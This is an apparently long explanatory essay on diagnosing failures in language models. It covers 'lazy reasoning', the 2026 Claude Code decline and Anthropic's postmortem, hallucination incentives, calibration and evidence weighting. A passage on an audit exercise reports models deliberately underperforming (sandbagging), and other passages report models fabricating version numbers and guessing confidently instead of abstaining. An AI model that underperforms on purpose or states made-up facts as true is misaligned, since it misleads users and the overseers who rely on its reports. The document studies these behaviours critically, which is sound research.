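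Some researchers call a model lazy for reasoning too much. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "lazy reasoning" to mean long, repetitive reflection that makes no progress. It reports this behavior in Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks that require several tool calls during a conversation. In one example, the user wants to set a travel budget of 50,000 yuan, and the tool accepts only dollars. Qwen3-8B identifies the two steps and goes over them repeatedly, but then calls the currency converter and the budget tool at the same time, with a placeholder for the dollar amount, instead of waiting for the conversion result.

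By this definition, a model that writes a great deal can be lazy, while Ma and Liu use the word for models that write too little. Judged by its token count, the same trace could therefore be lazy under one definition and hard-working under the other. Apple's researchers saw reasoning traces get shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, which people could also call laziness. Reporting what the model did, such as skipping three items or repeating a step six times, is more informative than calling it lazy.

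Xu and colleagues attribute the long reflection to an inability to break tasks down, because the Qwen3 models did better when a prompt made them plan the subtasks and carry them out one at a time. But if a prompt can bring out the ability, the models didn't entirely lack it, and Xu and colleagues themselves say that the models can reason well when given a structure. The prompt also supplied a method, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had been disengaged. The 8-billion-parameter model was then trained further on worked examples of breaking tasks down. On these conversations, its accuracy rose from 33.0% to 63.8%, and the share of its errors that Xu and colleagues attributed to lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6%.

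### What an improvement proves

Elicitation can improve a score by drawing out an ability the model already had, but it can also add something new, since a prompt may supply a method and training may teach a skill. A result like this therefore doesn't by itself show that the model could have done better all along, although Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits of language models may really be a lack of effort.

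Zhang and colleagues trained small models on correct solutions by a stronger model, choosing solutions whose lengths added up as their rule requires. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 54.5% to 59.5%. In a control, they trained the same model on correct solutions chosen without regard to length, and it reached 57.5%. Three of the five percentage points therefore came from imitating a better model, and that part of the gain is not evidence about whether the original model had been reasoning for long enough.

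The same problem arises when researchers look for deliberate underperformance. In a 2025 audit exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues found that training brought out the full performance of models that were underperforming on purpose, but sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not. Improvement after training is therefore a poor way to identify deliberate underperformance, even if training is a good way to find out what a model can do.

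Treating improvement after training as a sign that a model had been holding back could mislead. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are holding back, and that training raises the scores of all 10 and of 30 of the other 90. Only 10 of the 40 models that improve had been holding back, so inferring it from improvement would be wrong three times out of four.

The remark about the auditor gives better evidence of disengagement, because it doesn't change the weights or tell the agent how to do the task. An experimenter could strengthen the test by adding a third version of the request that includes an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the agent usually opens three of the five invoices with the plain request or the irrelevant sentence, but all five when it reads about the auditor, it was disengaged. Counting the opened invoices, as well as checking the total, shows that the agent did more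 work and that the better score wasn't luck.

Even if the agent does better when a request mentions auditors, that doesn't show it was deliberately withholding effort. It may have learned in training to answer plain requests quickly and requests that mention auditors carefully. If the agent doesn't improve, that wouldn't settle the question either, because a different request might still get a better answer.

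## How the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 was diagnosed

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it edited files it hadn't read, stopped before finishing and settled for quick fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them trading anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts across several forums to work out what had changed. In its postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic blamed three changes to its own software, only one of which lowered the model's effort.

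### The complaint and the logs

The most detailed evidence from outside the company came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. At the start of April she opened issue 42796, "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", on Claude Code's GitHub page. She posted as stellaraccident, an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects to her through LinkedIn. She analyzed 6,852 session files with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the agent reads a file, edits one or runs a command.

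*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published by the programmer benvanik (2026), gives the same counts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from his logs of four projects, so the figures seem to describe mainly one heavy user's work. However, Laurenzo said every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

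| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are good measures of what the agent did, but the comparison has a weak baseline. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the early period and more than 14,000 in each of the later ones. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first few days to 6.3 the following week, a larger drop than any later one. The user's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more across ten projects in early March.

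Another of the measures is weaker evidence than it looks. The user wrote a script that blocked the agent from stopping when it used phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue". The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but he added each phrase after an incident of that kind, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet. The published breakdowns also don't match the total of 173, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

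### Was the hidden reasoning to blame?

Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning text in early March. The logs contain all of it until 4 March, less than half on 8 March and none from 12 March. The analysis linked this change to the decline because a separate complaint about quality also dated from 8 March. Its inference was that the model was reasoning less and that hiding the text kept users from noticing.

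The logs support the claim that reasoning became shorter better than the claim that hiding the text was linked to this. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, a string whose length closely tracks that of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks where both were visible), so it can be used to estimate the length of hidden reasoning. The median estimate fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, before the hiding began. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all the text was hidden. If hiding the text had shortened the reasoning, most of the drop should have come in March.

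Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the issue and copied his answer to Hacker News. He said that hiding the text changed only the display, and that Claude might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs. His warning about having a model analyse its own transcripts is fair, but it doesn't explain the estimates based on signatures.

Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain the drop in reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each turn how long to reason. On 3 March (the postmortem says 4 March), Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium. The March change can't explain a drop in February, so the cause must be adaptive thinking or something else that changed at about the same time, such as the model itself.

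Cherny suggested a higher effort setting. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentator's blog post, Laurenzo answered that her team had already been using the maximum and that it hadn't helped. Anthropic closed the issue.

### Anthropic's three causes

The postmortem appeared about three weeks after Laurenzo's complaint. The last column of this table matches each change to the candidate causes and is not Anthropic's classification.

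| Change | In effect | Models affected | Fix | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Default raised again | Lack of effort |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Corrected in version 2.1.101 | Missing information |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Instruction removed | None of the four |

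Anthropic lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Users could change the setting, and the company added several reminders, but most stayed on medium. The model's reduced effort fits the definition of disengagement. Anthropic reversed the decision because users said they preferred the better results. The postmortem doesn't compare the two settings on the same tasks with figures, so it doesn't show how much of the decline the default caused.

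The bug removed information from the context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning there, so that on later turns the model can read why it made an edit. On 26 March Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. The software was supposed to clear it once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the software removed even the reasoning from the current turn.

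Suppose the model had worked out before lunch that it shouldn't rename a function because an outside program calls it. After lunch that conclusion would be gone, and the model might rename the function or spend time working it out again. This would look like carelessness to the user. A higher effort setting might have helped the model find the reason again, but it couldn't have restored the deleted text. Running the same task twice at the same setting, once straight through and once with a break of over an hour, would isolate the effect of the break.

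The word limits don't fit any of the four causes. Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The model had the files it needed and was following its instructions. Diagnosing the result as disengagement would suggest asking for more effort, which would leave the harmful instruction in place. The limit on text between tool calls might also have reduced the model's room to reason, if it was using that text to plan. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt, but doesn't explain how.

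### Why the causes were hard to separate

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline that came and went. The new default didn't affect users who had already chosen high effort, and the bug affected only sessions that had been left idle. Both were active from 26 March to 7 April. A user who raised the effort setting during that period, then returned to an idle session and still got bad work, could easily have concluded that low effort wasn't a cause. The invoice example had the same problem, because fixing either cause alone still gave a wrong total.

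Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but couldn't at first tell them from the ordinary variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made diagnosis harder. One of them changed how reasoning was displayed and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the bug took Anthropic more than a week once it started looking for it.

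Benchmarks were poorly suited to catching the bug because a benchmark that runs each task from start to finish never leaves a session idle for the hour needed to trigger it. *The Claude Code Nerf* points out that Marginlab, an outside service that tests Claude Code daily, was still reporting normal performance around the time of Laurenzo's issue.

Anthropic found the effect of the word limits by ablation, an intervention test that involves removing lines from the system prompt to measure what each one does. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no harm. After the complaints, the company used a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

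No single user could have noticed a drop of that size. If a model went from solving 80% of its tasks to 77%, an experimenter would need roughly 3,000 runs with the instruction and 3,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The postmortem doesn't give the number of runs or the number of evaluations that showed no drop. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

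Ablation can also miss causes. If two instructions each do the same harm on their own, removing either one changes nothing.

### The bug that one model found

During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the reasoning bug. With all the relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

This suggests that Opus 4.6 lacked some ability that Opus 4.7 had, because missing code no longer explains the failure. But Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran each model or at what effort setting. If both models had a 50% chance of finding the bug, one attempt each would produce this result a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6 might have found the bug on a second attempt or at a higher effort setting, so its failure doesn't prove that it lacked the ability.

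The comparison was also made in hindsight, when Anthropic knew which changes to check. An everyday reviewer has to find the rare serious bug among many harmless changes without raising too many false alarms. The postmortem doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the additional code, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of the code from that of the newer model. Anthropic responded by letting its reviewer read more repositories, which makes sense if missing information was part of the problem.

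### Complaints the postmortem doesn't explain

The postmortem is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check it against the usage data. The company had reasons to prefer some explanations to others, because many users suspected that it was saving money or running short of computing power, and it says that it never intentionally degrades its models. However, it admitted to embarrassing mistakes and gave specific dates and fixes for them. Willison (2026), a developer, concluded in a blog post about the postmortem that the users had been right about the decline and that the models themselves were not to blame. He relied on Anthropic's account, so his agreement isn't independent confirmation.

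The postmortem's largest gap is that it doesn't explain the decline in February. In benvanik's logs, the number of reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, and reached 1.6 by the end of March. About two thirds of the total fall came before the earliest change in the postmortem. The change in workload may explain some of this early decline. Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate for the rest, given when it was introduced, but the postmortem never mentions it.

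Cherny had suspected adaptive thinking. A few hours after his first reply, he reported on five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He recommended turning adaptive thinking off.

The transcripts show that the default setting wasn't the cause in those sessions, but they are weak evidence about adaptive thinking, because the turns with reasoning involved different tasks from the turns without it. Turning adaptive thinking off was the right test. The user who had sent the transcripts still got poor answers after doing so, while another reported a huge improvement. Neither user compared failure rates over repeated runs of the same task.

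*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had also set effort to the maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". The lowered default effort setting can't explain that, but the reasoning bug could if he often returned to idle sessions.

Some complaints came from people who weren't using Claude Code. Peter_Jaeger used Cursor, a rival programming tool that also offers Claude models. He wrote on its forum, in *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, that often only 20% of what he asked for got done. Anthropic says that its three changes didn't affect the API, through which other companies' products use its models, so his trouble may have come from Cursor's own software, harder tasks or a run of bad luck.

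The logs give little support to the theory that Anthropic cut reasoning at busy times. From 8 March, benvanik's estimates of reasoning length were about 18% lower outside US West Coast office hours than during them, though the estimates varied widely from hour to hour. Demand on Anthropic's servers may not follow those office hours, and one user's logs can't show what the company did for everyone else.

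## Confidence that does not match accuracy

A made-up version number, like the one in the Claude Code transcripts that Boris Cherny reviewed, does more harm when the model states it as fact. Miscalibrated confidence can explain why a model makes up an answer instead of saying that it doesn't know.

### Three measures of confidence

A model's "confidence" can mean the probability of the words in its answer, the agreement among repeated answers, or a percentage the model outputs. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of reasoning models, lists all three as established methods.

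The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If a model asked for someone's birthday gives "15" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "June" 0.3, the probability of "15 June" is 0.06. This figure depends on the wording, because "15 June" and "June 15" split the probability of a single date. It is also often unavailable. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that the best closed reasoning models generally don't reveal these probabilities.

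Checking whether a model's answers agree requires only asking it the same question several times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement shows that it was guessing. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did when Wu and Xiao withheld a document's definitions, and then comparing its answers is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

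A stated percentage is the easiest measure of confidence to obtain and often the only one a user sees, but the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that the number may reflect patterns in the training data, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. A model might give the same answer in six of ten samples and state 95% confidence each time, so a claim that it is "overconfident" should specify the measure.

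### Calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

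| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The ECE is 12.5 percentage points. The model is overconfident at every level, and it gets 71 of the 100 questions right.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, and vice versa. A model that answers 100 obscure questions at 30% confidence and gets 30 right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, although it is wrong 70 times. Another model that answers 100 easy questions at 60% confidence and gets 95 right has an ECE of 35 percentage points.

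A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence percentages are useful. If a model gets 71 of 100 questions right and states 71% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero, but nobody can tell from the percentages which 29 answers are wrong. Finding them requires the model's confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and AUROC measures how consistently it is.

### Errors that arise in training

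Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and attribute them partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a model that imitates text well will produce errors even if the text contains none.

The proof uses the model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. It counts a statement as valid if the model generates it with a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible false statements). Half of the test statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. The model's rate of errors when it generates text then has a lower limit:

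generation errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − (true statements ÷ false statements) − miscalibration

Suppose there are 1,000 possible false statements, so the threshold is 0.1%. Half of the test is divided equally among the false statements, so each makes up 0.05% of it. Every false statement that the model wrongly accepts adds 0.05% to the sorting errors, but the model generates it more than 0.1% of the time, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. True statements that the model wrongly rejects lead to a similar result as long as the two subtracted terms are small.

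For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the proof gives a more concrete limit. The share of these facts that the model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be wrong about at least about 20% of them. The limit rests on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. A model that imitates the text would state birthdays for people it hasn't seen about as often as the text does, and it would usually be wrong because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person.

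Pretraining doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. A model that answered only the questions in a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be miscalibrated in the proof's sense, which concerns how often a model generates statements, but the confidence percentages it states could still be perfectly calibrated.

The limit also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. Published books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Other errors come from poor methods. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one.

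### Why scoring rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". When a model is asked for someone's birthday, a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

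*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

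Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions choose a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If c is the probability that the answer is right, then:

expected score = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. These are the expected scores for a model with well-calibrated confidence:

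| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% confident should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The model doesn't have to state a percentage, because testers can vary the threshold and check whether it answers and abstains when it should.

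### Tests of the penalty, and objections

The *Nature* article tests the scoring on four models from late 2025. The researchers first put the SimpleQA questions without mentioning any scoring rule. They then added a check, in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers here follow from the scores that the article reports, so they may be off by a point:

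| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the check raised every model's score at every penalty.

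Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models and questions were the same, so some of the earlier wrong answers must have occurred because the models hadn't been told that a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. This is strong evidence that the models were overconfident on obscure facts.

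When the penalty is zero, the instructions tell the model always to answer, so the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The improvement at zero penalty therefore doesn't show that abstaining stops reducing accuracy once the rule is stated.

A more basic objection is that the experiment involved no training. It shows which procedure a scoreboard would favour, but not that existing scoreboards caused the models to guess. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical". Other parts of training could produce the same habit, since people who rate answers may prefer confident ones. Training two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, would test more directly whether the scoring causes the guessing.

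It is also unclear how much stated penalties would help in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. The scheme also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I think it was in June", which may be more useful to the reader than no answer.

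The argument about incentives seems right, since developers who select models on accuracy will tend to select models that guess. But developers can measure something else, and models that differ little in accuracy can differ a lot in how often they guess. The website Live in the Future lists "hallucination rates" for newer models on a question set called AA-Omniscience: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

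In these secondhand figures, GPT-5.5's 86% is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 usually guesses when it doesn't know, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often abstains. The site instead divides the 86% by an accuracy of 57% and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. That would require 86% of all questions to be wrong and 57% to be right, which adds up to 143%.

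### Whether more reasoning improves calibration

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on five sets of questions. The models typically stated more than 85% confidence, even when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on older, easier tests because their accuracy there was also high. A model that always states 90% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on a test where it gets 90% right, and 50 points on one where it gets 40% right.

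The researchers then ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, going from low to high raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence must also have risen, but only by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, more reasoning barely improved accuracy and made calibration worse. This makes sense if the models had never stored many of the facts needed, because reasoning seldom recovers missing facts.

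The clearest result is that more reasoning made the models more confident in wrong answers. On questions they got wrong at every level of reasoning, o3-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 points from the low to the high level, and Claude's rose by 2. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence.

A later paper, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, similarly finds that larger reasoning budgets lead to overconfidence, although it leaves open whether this comes from how models phrase things or from something deeper. But higher confidence after reasoning isn't a fault in itself. *CALIBER* points out that confidence before reasoning concerns whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards whether a particular answer is right. A model that solves 40% of equations of some type should state 40% confidence before attempting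 one. If it then finds a solution and confirms it by substitution, 95% may be justified. Researchers have to compare each figure with the accuracy it is meant to predict.

Asking a model to criticise its reasoning sometimes improves its calibration, but not reliably, at least for the generation of models tested here. Mei and colleagues gave each reasoning trace to a new session of the same model and asked for a revised confidence in the original answer. A neutral request made average calibration slightly worse, while a request to look for flaws improved it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers at 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

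### Doubt in the trace but not in the answer

A reasoning trace can contain doubts that the answer leaves out, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with unanswerable text questions. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) studies this with simulated videos of falling and colliding objects. It has 1,404 pairs, each with one answerable and one unanswerable version. In some unanswerable versions a wall hides the outcome, and in others the video stops before a chaotic process has settled. In the rest, only the question changes, for example to ask about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

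They tested 16 models with an ordinary prompt and again with an instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Abstained when it should, ordinary prompt | Abstained when it should, with instruction | Abstained when it shouldn't, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% |
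| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 57% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Think | 29% | 74% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 2.8% |

The instruction hardly changed accuracy on the answerable videos. Most of these models could therefore distinguish many unanswerable cases from answerable ones, but their answers reflected the difference only when the prompt included the instruction.

The researchers examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of these answers described things that weren't in the video. In the models that write reasoning traces, 17% to 24% of the traces contained a doubt that was missing from the final answer, so omitted doubt accounts for only a minority of the failures. In the rest, either the model had no doubt or the trace didn't show it.

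Qwen3-VL Think had the highest rate of doubt, 24%, yet with the ordinary prompt it abstained less often than Qwen3-VL Instruct, which doesn't reason first. Pramono and colleagues conclude that Think overrides its own doubts. With about 100 answers per model, though, the difference between 17% and 24% could be chance. Think also abstained more often than Instruct when the instruction made clear that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer, so its reasoning seems to have been useful in that case. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, switching reasoning on raised abstention from 34% to 49% even with the ordinary prompt.

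The researchers also looked for signs of uncertainty in three open models by training a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether a question was answerable. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best AUROC was 0.91. That classifier was trained on videos with a wall and tested on unanswerable questions about unobstructed videos, so it can't have worked just by detecting walls. Other combinations scored much lower, down to 0.57, and the researchers picked the best layer for each one after seeing the results.

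When the prompt included the instruction, adding the signal for "unanswerable" to the Qwen model's activations raised its abstention rate on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. With the ordinary prompt, the same change had almost no effect, which suggests that this prompt blocks abstention in that model even when the signal is strong. The block was weaker in a Gemma model and absent in a LLaVA model, so it isn't a general property of language models.

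### What overconfidence explains

Overconfidence is rarely the only cause of a wrong answer, because correcting it usually doesn't make the answer right. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong birthdays for Kalai because it couldn't produce the right date. Its tendency to guess explains why it gave a date instead of declining to answer.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model to report its confidence after it finishes reasoning. The training rewarded justified confidence and penalized confident errors. The rate of confident errors fell by more than a factor of ten, and most of the remaining errors came with low confidence, which made them easier to spot. The training didn't reduce the accuracy of the model's reasoning, but it also didn't remove the causes of its mistakes.

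A model can sometimes use its uncertainty about an answer to find a better one. When the four models in the *Nature* article had to answer every question and could pick the better of two attempts, their accuracy rose by one or two percentage points. Better judgment of their own answers corrected few errors in this test, although often neither attempt was right.

Overconfidence can do more damage in an agent, because confidence affects what it does next. An agent that is too sure of its code may skip the tests that would have exposed a bug. Better calibration could lead it to run the tests and fix the bug, but wouldn't explain why it wrote the bug in the first place. Skipping the tests would also look like a lack of effort. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could ask the agent, just before it decides whether to test, how likely the code is to work. If the agent says 60% and still skips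 the tests, it didn't skip them because it was sure the code worked.

Underconfidence alone can cause a failure. Suppose a model answers only when it is at least 75% confident. If it has the right answer and its chance of being right is 90%, but it estimates that chance at 60%, it will abstain. It has the knowledge and reasoning ability it needs, so better calibration alone would let it answer.

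## Evidence given too much or too little weight

A model can give the right probability and then react wrongly to the next piece of evidence. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a coin sees one head in two tosses. The best estimate of the chance of heads is 50%, and it would also be 50% after twenty heads in forty tosses. But one more head should raise the first estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%. Calibration error can't reveal a mistake in the size of these updates, because it depends only on the current probability.

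Evidence weight is the amount of new evidence needed to change the probability a model gives an answer. If the weight is too high, the model keeps an answer it should change, and if it is too low, the model drops a well-supported answer at the first objection.

### Measuring weight with a coin

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured evidence weight in nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each prompt described a coin with an unknown but fixed chance of heads. An ideal observer who starts with no preference among the possible chances, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should predict:

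chance of heads on the next toss = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

To set the model's belief, the researchers showed it a record of the tosses, gave it a summary of the counts, told it what probability some source had reported, or instructed it to assume a probability. In some models they also changed the internal activations directly. A record and a summary of the same tosses contain the same evidence, so an ideal observer would treat them identically.

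They then measure the belief in two ways. The "continuation" is the probability the model assigns to H as the next outcome in the text. The "estimate" is its answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely heads is on the next toss. A record of 64 tosses strongly affected Llama 3.1 8B's continuation but hardly affected its estimate of heads in 100 tosses, so a measured weight applies only to the method used to measure it.

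Finally, the researchers added new tosses, usually sixteen with either 25% or 75% heads, and took the reading again. They fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

new prediction = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

Here a is what remains of the old belief, S is the response to the new evidence, and c is a constant. If m is the number of new tosses, the weight of the old belief is:

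w = m · a/S

An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones predicts (64 × old share + 16 × new share + 1) ÷ 82. The coefficients are a = 64/82 on the old share and S = 16/82 on the new share, so the old belief counts as w = 16 × a/S = 64 tosses, exactly the number behind it. If a model understates every change by half, w is still correct, because a and S are both halved and their ratio stays the same.

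### The same tosses in two forms

The models seldom gave 64 tosses a weight of 64. These are the weights of their estimates for five of the nine:

| Model | Record, heads in 100 tosses | Summary, heads in 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
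| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The nine models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when shown a record, and of 9 to 151 when shown a summary. Larger models did no better, as the weights were off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models and 2.1 in the other six, which had up to 32 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues also made a more direct comparison that doesn't need the formula. They took records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did it move a similar distance after both, and only when the question was about the next toss. Because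 the direction of the error differs between models, no single correction would fix it.

According to the researchers, these models don't keep a count of their evidence. Instead, the models work out the belief again from the text each time they answer, and the form of the text affects what they recover. To test this, the researchers blocked Llama 3.1 8B from looking back at the first 48 tosses of a record. The record retained 34% of its effect on the prediction and 29% of its weight.

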